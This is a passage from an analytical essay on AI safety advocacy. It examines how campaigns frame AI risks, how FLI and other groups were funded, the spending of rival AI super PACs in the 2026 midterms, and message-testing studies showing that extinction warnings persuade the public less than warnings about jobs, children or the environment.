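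None of this rules out a campaign about chatbots and children. The essay recommends giving each political side its own reason to care, which is roughly what FLI did in New Orleans. It mainly objects to the unrelated disputes that allies bring with them. The experience of Humans First strongly supports this objection, because the disputes around it were not about AI. Kremer said that she and the group's progressives disagreed about Trump and Harris, and that their followers would never trust a joint organisation. Before the Kenilworth protest, some progressives wrote to Spaziani because they feared that Humans First stood for white nationalism and attacks on women's rights. At the protest, reporters asked her about 6 January.

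One reader objected that safety-minded people had already lost a lot by avoiding the left. If they had shared its suspicion of corporate motives, the reader argued, they might not have gone to work for the companies now racing to build advanced AI. The author replied that much of the left regards AI as a scam and so rejects the premise that it will be transformative. Another reader defended campaigners who take up several causes, arguing that someone who spends decades trying to save the world should also help to make it worth living in. That may be good advice for a person, but it doesn't address the point about persuading strangers.

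### Whether the entry point is candid

Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI thinks advisers who believe AI could cause human extinction are dishonest if they hide that belief from politicians. By that standard, the honesty of most of these campaigns looks doubtful. Yet an organisation can have more than one honest concern, and nobody involved in Ban Deepfakes needed to pretend that sexual deepfakes were harmful. People who signed got a campaign for the law it described, and they lost nothing if FLI also hoped that developer liability would be useful later.

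The declaration lists a ban on superintelligence as its third principle but says little about why FLI wants it. The television advertisements reveal even less. A viewer in Michigan could agree with every word of "Hands" without learning that its sponsor wants to prohibit a technology. This is selective more than deceptive, because the whole argument would not fit in thirty seconds and FLI states its views openly elsewhere. Humans First is harder to defend. Spaziani, who had helped to organise the Kenilworth protest, knew nothing about Kremer and learned of her part in 6 January from a journalist on the day of the protest. The group also did not answer when Transformer asked whether it had funders other than CAIS.

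A campaign for the general public can be more open about its aims. Humans in Control, a cross-party group founded in January 2026, announced that it wants AI to help people and companies to be held responsible for harm, and that it hopes to make AI safeguards matter in the 2028 election. In the same announcement, it gave its ultimate aim as a "verifiable international agreement to not build AI we cannot control". It is too early to tell whether this openness will drive members away.

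Silence about the larger aim matters most where one aim can be achieved without the other. An AI company could make its chatbots safe for children, pay for its own power stations and compensate every worker it replaced, and still be building superintelligence. Many of the people who had joined over those issues would then have what they wanted and could leave, but the organisers would still face the danger they had feared from the start.

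## Who paid for which framing

FLI could afford television advertisements about children and about work in 2026 largely because a cryptocurrency donor had given it several hundred million dollars five years earlier. That gift was unusually large, but AI safety groups have often relied on a few people who grew rich in technology. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the investor Peter Thiel was once MIRI's lead donor.

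Donors may decide what a movement talks about. Alternatively, organisations may choose their own message and then find donors who agree with it, or an unconditional gift may free a group to say things other donors would not fund. FLI is a good test of these explanations because it has changed its main message several times and its tax filings go back to 2014.

### Musk's gift for research

Elon Musk promised FLI $10 million in January 2015, just after the Puerto Rico conference. That July, FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects from nearly 300 applicants, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, which compiles figures from other sources. Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million because FLI had more good proposals than it could pay for. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the money for Open Philanthropy, now called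 Coefficient Giving.

Nick Bostrom received $1.5 million for a research centre, and MIRI received about $300,000. Projects on human control of autonomous weapons and on the economic effects of AI received roughly $100,000 each. Musk therefore mainly funded the research that FLI's January letter had recommended. He had been at the conference and may have influenced the plan, but nothing in the grants suggests that he steered FLI towards its campaign against autonomous weapons that summer.

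FLI was a small organisation in those years. Its income never exceeded $3.3 million a year before 2021, according to the filings collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, so Musk's $10 million cannot have arrived all at once. FLI reported no spending on salaries in that period. In 2017, when it held the Asilomar conference and released *Slaughterbots*, it spent just under $2 million in total. By 2020 its income had fallen to $482,479.

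### Buterin's cryptocurrency

In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave FLI some of his Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. Its creators had sent him half of their supply to promote it, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. Longterm Wiki puts the value of his donation at $665.8 million, close to the $670.5 million in total contributions that FLI reported for the year.

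FLI received much less than that when it sold the coins. It reported losses on asset sales of $123.6 million in 2021 and $90 million in 2022. Subtracting both from the value of the gift leaves about $452 million. FLI's net assets also fell in 2022 by $61 million more than its reported income and spending explain. If coins it still held had lost that much value, the gift produced closer to $390 million.

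Most of the money soon left the accounts of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which granted $372.7 million to charitable organisations in 2022 and finished the year with less than $12 million. In 2025 a single donor provided 99% of FLI's revenue, according to its *Financial Statements*. The donor was evidently the Lightcone Foundation, which gave $45.2 million and has FLI's executive director on its board. FLI says that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, and Lightcone probably holds some of it.

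The Future of Life Institute (FLI) states in *Finances* that Buterin has no formal or informal part in its decisions, and his public comments support this. In 2026 he said his gift did not mean he agreed with FLI's political position. According to CryptoPotato, he feared that large-scale campaigning for AI safety might encourage authoritarianism or provoke resistance around the world. But he praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration as a "very good philosophical path forward", as quoted in Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires*.

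### FLI's campaign spending

The table compares FLI's finances with its main public work. Income is counted after losses on asset sales, which is why the 2022 figure is negative.

| Year | Income | Spending | Main public work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.1 million | $1.7 million | Letters on research and on autonomous weapons |
| 2017 | $2.3 million | $2.0 million | Asilomar Principles; *Slaughterbots* |
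| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | Letter to the European Commission |
| 2021 | $549.5 million | $16.1 million | Grants on existential risk; second *Slaughterbots* film |
| 2022 | −$85.6 million | $379.0 million | Mostly grants to other charities |
| 2023 | $4.7 million | $16.3 million | Pause letter |
| 2024 | $21.3 million | $17.4 million | Campaign to Ban Deepfakes |
| 2025 | $45.4 million | $46.2 million | Statement on Superintelligence |

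In 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent roughly $1.9 million on media and outreach, or 11% of its budget of about $17 million. In 2025 it spent about three times as much, $5.8 million, but its budget had also grown, so the share was only 12.5%. It gave $26.7 million in grants to other charities that year. FLI does not divide its media spending by campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how much went to the superintelligence statement. But the $8 million ceiling for Protect What's Human in 2026 was higher than FLI's entire media and outreach spending in 2025.

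The number of paid staff also grew. FLI's payroll reached $5 million in 2025. FLI's staff produced the 2023 pause letter, and FLI could hardly have employed them on its 2020 income.

### Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn

Open Philanthropy became the largest donor to AI safety. Longterm Wiki estimates that it has given $336 million since 2014, about 60% of all outside funding. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of FLI, has given more than $150 million by the same estimate, mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He has also donated to FLI, where he is one of five directors.

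Open Philanthropy gave much of its money to institutions that advise governments. Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* lists many of the grants.

| Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for safety work | $30 million | 2017 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million | Before its 2019 launch |
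| The same centre | $42 million | 2021 |
| First group of fellows in the US government and think tanks | Nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | $5.2 million | Late 2022 |
| RAND, for AI risks | $5.5 million | April 2023 |
| RAND, for biosecurity | $10 million | May 2023 |

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Research on how to persuade everyone else cost far less. Social Change Lab asked donors on Manifund for $52,750 to compare how different warnings about AI affect people's willingness to act. Its recent funders were mostly from outside AI safety and included the Climate Emergency Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation.

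### Foundations that fund AI ethics

AI ethics groups have drawn more on established foundations. The Ford Foundation's 2023 grant to the Algorithmic Justice League was about a quarter the size of Open Philanthropy's grant to CAIS less than a year earlier. But in November 2023, ten philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, a sum of the same order as Open Philanthropy's total funding for AI safety since 2014.

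Counting only charitable grants also understates the resources behind AI ethics. Campos and Schiff point out that governments and companies have created jobs in ethical and responsible AI, and that government AI strategies very often include long sections on ethics. The safety community needed private donors more because, for most of its history, few universities or governments would pay people to study extinction. Loi and colleagues complained of "outsized resources" for longtermist causes. They have a good case if they mean gifts from billionaires, but the comparison might come out differently if it included salaries in universities, companies and public agencies.

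### Whether donors chose the message

In spring 2023, FLI, CAIS and PauseAI all took warnings about advanced AI to the public within about ten weeks. Donors' wishes don't easily explain this. FLI had Buterin's money, CAIS had a recent grant from Open Philanthropy, and PauseAI began with a volunteer who had put his job on hold. All three had just seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that is a much simpler explanation than a common plan among their funders.

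Open Philanthropy could have funded CAIS because CAIS was already worried about extinction, and not to buy its message, even though the grant came roughly half a year before CAIS's statement on extinction. CAIS already worked on catastrophic risk, and David Krueger, an academic, says the statement was his idea.

The clearest example of fundraising affecting a message is ControlAI's campaign against deepfakes, which it ran partly to attract funding. The need for money pushed ControlAI towards a near-term framing, while critics of extinction funding would expect the opposite. This also suggests that the donors who paid for research on extinction were less willing to pay for public campaigns about it.

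Donors probably had more influence over whom the movement addressed. Open Philanthropy paid for think tanks and congressional fellows, so people who wanted to brief officials had more places to apply for jobs than people who wanted to organise voters. This would have strengthened the inside strategy even if no donor asked a grantee to change its message.

After 2021, FLI could ignore such preferences. It refuses money from Big Tech and from any company trying to build human-level AI, naming Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. A group that wants to prohibit superintelligence could not safely depend on companies that hope to build it. FLI did not need the approval of its largest donor, Buterin, either, as his objections show. But this freedom does not explain which danger FLI chose to emphasise. FLI used much the same money to call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025 and,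 less than four months later, to begin advertising about work and children.

### Politico's report on congressional fellows

Politico's report provoked the first large dispute about this funding in Washington. Open Philanthropy had helped create the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation for the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting the licensing plan that FLI and Encode later endorsed in outline, also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI.

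American law allows non-profits to pay for such fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows should not work on issues their funder has an interest in. He called the arrangement "a conflict of interest", because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might give AI only "one shot" before losing interest.

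Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, select fellows for their views on long-term risk or assign them to offices. Open Philanthropy said it had taken no active part in choosing or placing fellows. In a 2022 document, however, it had said the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also welcomed ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. Zwetsloot would not tell Politico how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

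These facts support the demand for disclosure more than the claim of control. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on a law about computer chips, and Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology. Politico also reported a more direct attempt to influence Congress. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, emailed a licensing proposal to policy groups, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal was unfinished.

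### Donors' ties to Anthropic

Anthropic appears in most of the accusations because of its close ties to the donors. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors. In 2023, a senior Open Philanthropy employee sat on the company's board, and the foundation's former head, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Jason Matheny of RAND had joined the trust that oversees Anthropic.

Rival political groups, including those backed by Meta and OpenAI, say that the safety community promotes regulation that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, who complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", has since started an AI super PAC of his own. (A super PAC is an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.)

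Moskovitz answered in 2023 that any profit from his Anthropic shares would go to philanthropy, and that he had invested for the same reason he donated to safety groups. Giving the profit away removes the motive of personal enrichment, but a foundation that expects money from a company still gains when the company does well. Anthropic responds that good regulation requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

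The policies that donors' grantees supported do not fit well with the accusation that the funding was meant to help Anthropic. Matheny recommended licences for developers of advanced AI, and Alstott circulated his plan for them. But Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that licensing "looks like picking winners". Tallinn sits on the board of FLI, which wants to prohibit superintelligence.

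Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who criticised its safety practices, made a more plausible complaint. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many safety advocates risked being "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much, though he said the advocates were not trying to help them. Advocates influenced in this way would stay silent about a pause or a ban, which would be harder to detect than a campaign for a law that a company favours.

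Sacks's explanation for the public's dislike of AI does not fit well with how donors spent their money, which went mostly to researchers and officials. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk below job losses and damage to relationships. If donors had created the public's hostility, people would probably be more worried about the danger the donors cared about most.

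### The rival networks in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors first spent openly on American elections in the 2026 midterms. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that do not disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The main networks were Leading the Future, which wanted light regulation, and Public First, which wanted stronger safeguards.

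Leading the Future started in August 2025. By the end of the year it and its affiliates had raised $50.8 million, including $12.5 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Both men eventually gave $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

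In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit with three associated super PACs. WYSU (2026) quoted Anthropic's reason, that the group "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". Anthropic therefore funded a group that defended state AI laws rather than one that demanded a pause. The group's message appears to match its donor's preference, though Anthropic may have chosen a group that already agreed with it.

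| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic |
| Aim | One national set of rules, overriding state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main subjects of advertisements | Immigration, Trump, health care | Immigration, Trump, health care |
| New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

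Both networks had affiliates for each party and largely left AI out of their advertisements, according to Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads*. Even the network that existed to promote AI safeguards thought it could win more votes by talking about other issues, so the results are weak evidence of how voters would respond to near-term or existential messages about AI.

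### What the election money achieved

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Fortune (2026) put the spending for Bores at $19 million, including money from other groups that favoured safeguards. Lasher told both AI companies that he would not take his cues "from either of you" on children, jobs or the environment. Bores said the money had at least helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

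Leading the Future had a better record elsewhere. When CNBC counted, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. A fund can inflate such a record by supporting candidates who would win anyway, a practice White (2026) documented among cryptocurrency funds in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

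Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's investigation for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). A watchdog alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

Sataua (2026) reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, most of it before November. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

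Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though its own largest investment had failed in June. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Democrats won control of Congress that night, so many of the Republicans would probably have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) thought anger about data centres had contributed to the Democratic victories.

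White saw the contest between the networks as a commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, each trying to pull regulation in its own direction. That suspicion is reasonable given who the donors were, and Lasher's speech suggests that some politicians shared it. Anthropic's support brought the AI safety community more money than most of its own campaigns had ever had, but it also gave opponents a current example of an AI company funding the case for regulation.

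## What message tests show about the public

The super PACs that fought over AI policy in 2026 hardly mentioned AI in their advertisements. Campaigners who do want to talk about it have to decide which danger will make the public care, and for years they relied largely on instinct. The Seismic Foundation and two partners compared messages directly in the United States in October 2025, and Social Change Lab did the same in Britain in March 2026. Messages about extinction came last in both tests and those about near-term harms did better, but neither group has shown that a better message would produce a bigger movement.

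### Concern, salience, support and action

Concern is how worried people are about a harm, or how likely they think it is. It is separate from salience (how they rank the harm among other problems), support for a particular policy, and willingness to act, for instance by signing a petition. Someone can believe that AI may destroy humanity and favour a law to prevent it, but rank that risk below paying the rent and never contact a politician. Campaigners often quote a poll on one of these four things as if it also measured the others.

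The table gives an example of each. YouGov, polling for Yahoo News, asked about the end of humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The ranking comes from a Seismic survey that Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues describe in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). The figures from Gallup and Social Change Lab appear in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on LessWrong.

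| Outcome | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | 1,770 US adults, October 2025 | 53% thought AI somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity |
| Salience | About 10,000 people in five countries, June 2025 | AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment |
| Support | US adults, October 2025 | 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if they slowed development |
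| Action | 3,467 British adults, March 2026 | More than a quarter signed a real petition for AI regulation |

People are much more likely to agree that something is dangerous than to bring it up themselves. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any answers. An estimated 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear or similar weapons, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. A year later, more than half of Americans told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity. The two surveys differ in country and date, but the form of the question probably explains most of the gap. In the YouGov survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful.

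### Whether fear of losing control has faded

Published accounts disagree about whether concern about losing control of AI has fallen. According to the LessWrong essay, Seismic found that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and Scala, who work at Seismic, write with their co-authors that it has held steady at around 60%, and they cite Seismic's report as part of their evidence.

The steady figure is more credible. Seismic ran its five-country survey only once, in June 2025, so it could not have measured a two-year decline. The 67% therefore probably comes from an earlier survey with its own questions, countries and sample. The essay does not give the wording of either question. If one pollster asked whether people were worried at all and another asked them to pick their main worries, 36% and 60% could both be accurate for the same year.

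Later polls also fit poorly with a collapse. In October 2025, 63% of YouGov's respondents thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. Americans On AI, a regular survey of a representative panel run by NORC at the University of Chicago, found in its first round that 71% thought AI smarter than humans at most tasks was already here or likely. The same share said this about AI being used to build weapons of mass destruction, and 77% about AI behaving in ways its developers did not intend. That last question covers any misbehaving chatbot, so the answers are weak evidence that people fear an AI takeover. In Britain, the think tank IPPR reported in April 2026 that concern about AI was rising sharply, according to WiredGov. In an AP-NORC poll that October, most American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

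None of this proves that fear of extinction has grown. Trippenbach and colleagues found no strong evidence that it had by late 2025, and they cite several surveys in which both experts and the public considered catastrophe unlikely. Those surveys are hard to reconcile with YouGov's 53%. Answers to questions about the end of the world depend heavily on the wording, the time limit and that week's news, so there is good reason to distrust any trend assembled from different pollsters' results.

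### Seismic's five-country survey

Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships, slightly more than the 57% who were concerned about jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might develop a romantic relationship with an AI. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average.

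Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as part of a wider set of changes that make life less secure, not as a separate problem. People who already feel that the system works against them are the most suspicious of AI. This would explain how AI can rank low on a list of problems while many people dislike it, since a person worried about AI and work may answer "unemployment".

Seismic also looked for people campaigners could easily mobilise. It gave respondents 15 pairs of opposing statements and asked where they stood between the two statements in each pair. It then used a statistical method to combine questions that people tended to answer alike, and sorted respondents into 20 groups with similar views. Seismic picked out five groups that were unusually active in politics and also unusually worried about AI or exposed to it at work.

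Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of the five groups. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, use AI enthusiastically but fear for their white-collar jobs. "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million, are generally older and more affluent, vote regularly, sign petitions and worry more about society than about their own work. Among them, 57% were concerned about AI making decisions in warfare. A campaign about job loss would suit the first group much better than the second.

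### How Seismic tested messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, the researchers tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. They asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random.

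This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, makes people choose between messages, because many would call every message important on an ordinary rating scale. A message's score rises when people pick it as the best of four and falls when they pick it as the worst, so a message picked equally often as best and worst scores about zero. Each respondent saw 60 messages, counting repeats, so each of the 18 appeared a little more than three times per person, or about 3,500 times in the whole test.

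| Theme | Overall result | Where it did comparatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | High, and the most consistent | The same group; women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Often picked as least persuasive | Ages 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Often picked as least persuasive | Ages 35 to 44 |
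| Existential risk | Lowest average | Ages 18 to 24, where it came fourth of six |

In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". It did slightly better in their detailed results, coming last or second to last in most groups but ahead of two other themes among the youngest adults.

MaxDiff is good at ordering messages but does not measure how well any of them works. It would have ranked the 18 messages from first to last whether all of them were powerful or all were useless. No group went without a message, so the test cannot show whether reading about extinction, or about jobs, makes anyone more likely to act than reading nothing. Respondents also only said what would move them, and none had to sign anything.

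The focus groups give a reason for caution about messages on jobs. Participants cared deeply about work, but they rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. Worry about AI that leads a worker to take an evening course does not help a campaign for regulation.

### Searches about suicide and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues also compared worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and stayed very low otherwise. The Bletchley Park summit that November had little effect. Searches for "AI suicide" rose with reports of three deaths: a Belgian man in 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III in 2024 and 16-year-old Adam Raine in August 2025. The reports about Raine coincided with the first large rise in searches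 for "AI regulation".

The timing suggests a link, since a parent who reads about a dead teenager and a chatbot has an obvious reason to ask what the law allows. But Google scales searches to the highest point on the chart, so the huge peak of August 2025 makes everything before it look close to zero. People can also search for a news story without caring about the subject for long, and Trippenbach and colleagues accept that searches do not necessarily predict lasting political activity.

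### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers to explain why people respond badly to a warning that they might die. The first is avoidance of mortality. According to terror management theory, people reminded of death defend themselves by clinging to their existing view of the world and dismissing the reminder. On this account, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attracts attention and then triggers this defence.

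They also point to exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Many arguments for urgency depend on AI helping to build better AI at an accelerating rate, and those arguments sound far-fetched to a person who pictures steady progress. The remaining barrier is that nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so people have no personal reference points for one. People remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to themselves.

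The researchers took all three barriers from studies of other subjects and did not test them. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the barriers operate with AI. The message test shows that messages about extinction did badly, but it cannot explain why.

The mortality explanation looks the weakest, partly because of the researchers' own examples. They argue that stories about suicides engage the public, yet those stories are about death. They also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with raising concern about nuclear weapons. They attribute this exception to viewers' knowledge of Hiroshima and many viewers' memories of the Second World War. That makes sense if the problem is a lack of reference points, but people who avoid thoughts of death should have avoided the film too. Hoes and Gilardi also found that existential headlines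 raised readers' estimates of AI's capacity for catastrophe, which suggests that people do not simply shut such messages out.

### The Social Change Lab trial

Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial, which is a better way to measure a message's effect. It registered its plans in advance and tested arguments about 11 harms, including environmental damage, job loss, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. After people read the arguments, the researchers measured their willingness to act and gave them a real petition for AI regulation.

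The lab summarised its results in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), which ZNetwork republished. Environmental harm ranked first and extinction last. Job loss, the harm people mention most often without prompting, "ranked much lower" than the environment. The LessWrong essay gives four scores from the lab's index of willingness to act: 100 for the environment, 58 for job loss, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction.

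Other evidence supports the environmental result. In an online experiment, Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, found that negative messages about AI's environmental impact raised support for regulation and lowered support for government subsidies. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. Gallup found in 2026 that 71% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. The most common reasons for opposing data centres were environmental, including water, energy and noise.

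Environmental arguments also have an advantage that has little to do with AI. Climate campaigners have spent decades teaching people what to do about pollution, and people who already sign environmental petitions need little persuasion to sign another. The trial's results may partly reflect how many such people there are in Britain.

### What 14 out of 100 means

An index can produce a gap this wide from a large difference or a tiny one, so these scores do not show that the environmental argument was seven times as effective as the one about extinction. The summaries do not explain how the lab calculated the index. It cannot have used the common method of simply setting the weakest harm at 0 and the strongest at 100, because extinction was the weakest and scored above 0. Zero must stand for something else, such as the answers of people who read no argument, or the index may combine several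 measures on which extinction was not always last.

The table shows two invented sets of results, either of which would produce the published scores, assuming that zero stands for people who read nothing and that the index tracks petition signatures.

| Argument read | Index | Signatures if the effects were large | Signatures if the effects were small |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.0% | 25.0% |
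| Extinction | 14 | 21.4% | 25.3% |
| Job loss | 58 | 25.8% | 26.2% |
| Environment | 100 | 30.0% | 27.0% |

Changing a campaign's subject from extinction to the environment would gain it nearly nine more signatures for every hundred readers if the effects were large, but fewer than two if they were small. With effects that small, a campaigner might do better by improving the design of the web page.

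Some differences between the harms could also be due to chance. If each of the 3,467 participants read about one harm, there were about 315 people per argument. With roughly a quarter of people signing, two groups of that size would have to differ by about seven percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The first invented gap is larger than that, and the second is much smaller. A detailed scale of willingness to act can detect smaller differences than a count of signatures, as can having each person read several arguments, so the lab's ranking may be more reliable than this suggests. But the order of harms ranked close together could easily change in another sample.

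More than a quarter of participants signed the petition, which shows that many people will take a small action when offered the chance. That figure covers the whole trial, so it does not show whether readers of the environmental argument signed more often than readers of the extinction argument.

Despite these doubts, the finding that extinction ranked at the bottom is worth taking seriously, because two groups reached it independently, in different countries and with different methods.

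### Where job loss really stands

Jobs ranked first in Seismic's test but well below the top in Social Change Lab's. Some readers of the British trial have called job loss one of the weakest arguments for getting people to act, although it scored four times as high as extinction. Both can be true if most of the 11 harms scored between 58 and 100, which would give job loss a middling score but a low rank.

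The difference between the two studies is also smaller than it looks, because Seismic did not test the environment, the theme that won in Britain. Jobs beat the five other themes Seismic tested, which were children, weapons, inequality, mental health and extinction. In both studies, jobs did better than extinction.

The remaining difference is probably between worrying about AI and treating it as a political issue. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effects on work, along with substantial demand for government action. They set out to explain why AI had nevertheless not become strongly polarising. Seismic's focus groups suggest an answer, since people who see retraining as their own responsibility will not blame a politician for failing to protect them.

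### Anger and nearness

The lab found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, while anxiety and fear did not predict it. People were also more willing to act against harms they thought were happening now and harms to others, especially people they felt responsible for. A data centre fits this pattern well because, unlike most arguments about a future superintelligence, it involves an owner to be angry with, a date for the planning meeting and neighbours who will live beside it.

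The lab randomly assigned which argument each person received, but not how angry they felt. People who are already active in politics may get angry more easily, in which case making a calm person angry would not turn them into an activist. The lab had also expected anger to matter before it ran the trial, having described it in Waging Nonviolence (2025) as the most obvious ingredient of a social movement.

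Evidence from real petitions is less encouraging. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes a study of 24,785 petitions on Change.org and the posts that shared them on X. Outraged language helped petitions spread but did not always lead people to sign, so anger may be better for reaching people than for recruiting them. Anger also has an obvious drawback for a movement that had to condemn an attack on an executive's home in April 2026.

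### A poor message or a poor topic

Seismic tested only three of the thousands of messages that campaigners could write about existential risk. If those three were dull, the theme would score badly even if the topic was promising. The mental health theme scored badly mainly because of one of its three messages, a first-person line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt reality. Without that message, the theme scored about zero and would have looked ordinary.

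Trippenbach and colleagues think the theme mattered more than the writing, because messages about jobs and children did well in several styles. This is reasonable for those two themes but less convincing for extinction, where there are many possible arguments and making them vivid takes more skill.

The results for weapons are evidence that the choice of message matters. In the British trial, reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. In Seismic's test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, though both themes concern mass death.

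*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a separate experiment, led by Tabi Ward, that supports the same conclusion. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Some stories followed one victim and others used statistics. Every story raised concern. The most compelling one described a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was the only story about an invented event, and the rest were taken from news reports.

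So people can respond to a catastrophe that has not happened. Readers probably respond differently to the two messages because they know what a weapon does and can imagine being near one, while "AI could cause human extinction" does not explain how a computer program would kill anyone. Campaigners could explain this, but if they used warfare as the example, their new supporters might want an arms treaty rather than action on extinction risk.

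What a test measures also matters. Stories with a victim were good at raising concern in Ward's experiment, but when people in Seismic's test chose what would make them act, emotional storytelling did worse than plain statements of risk.

### What the tests leave out

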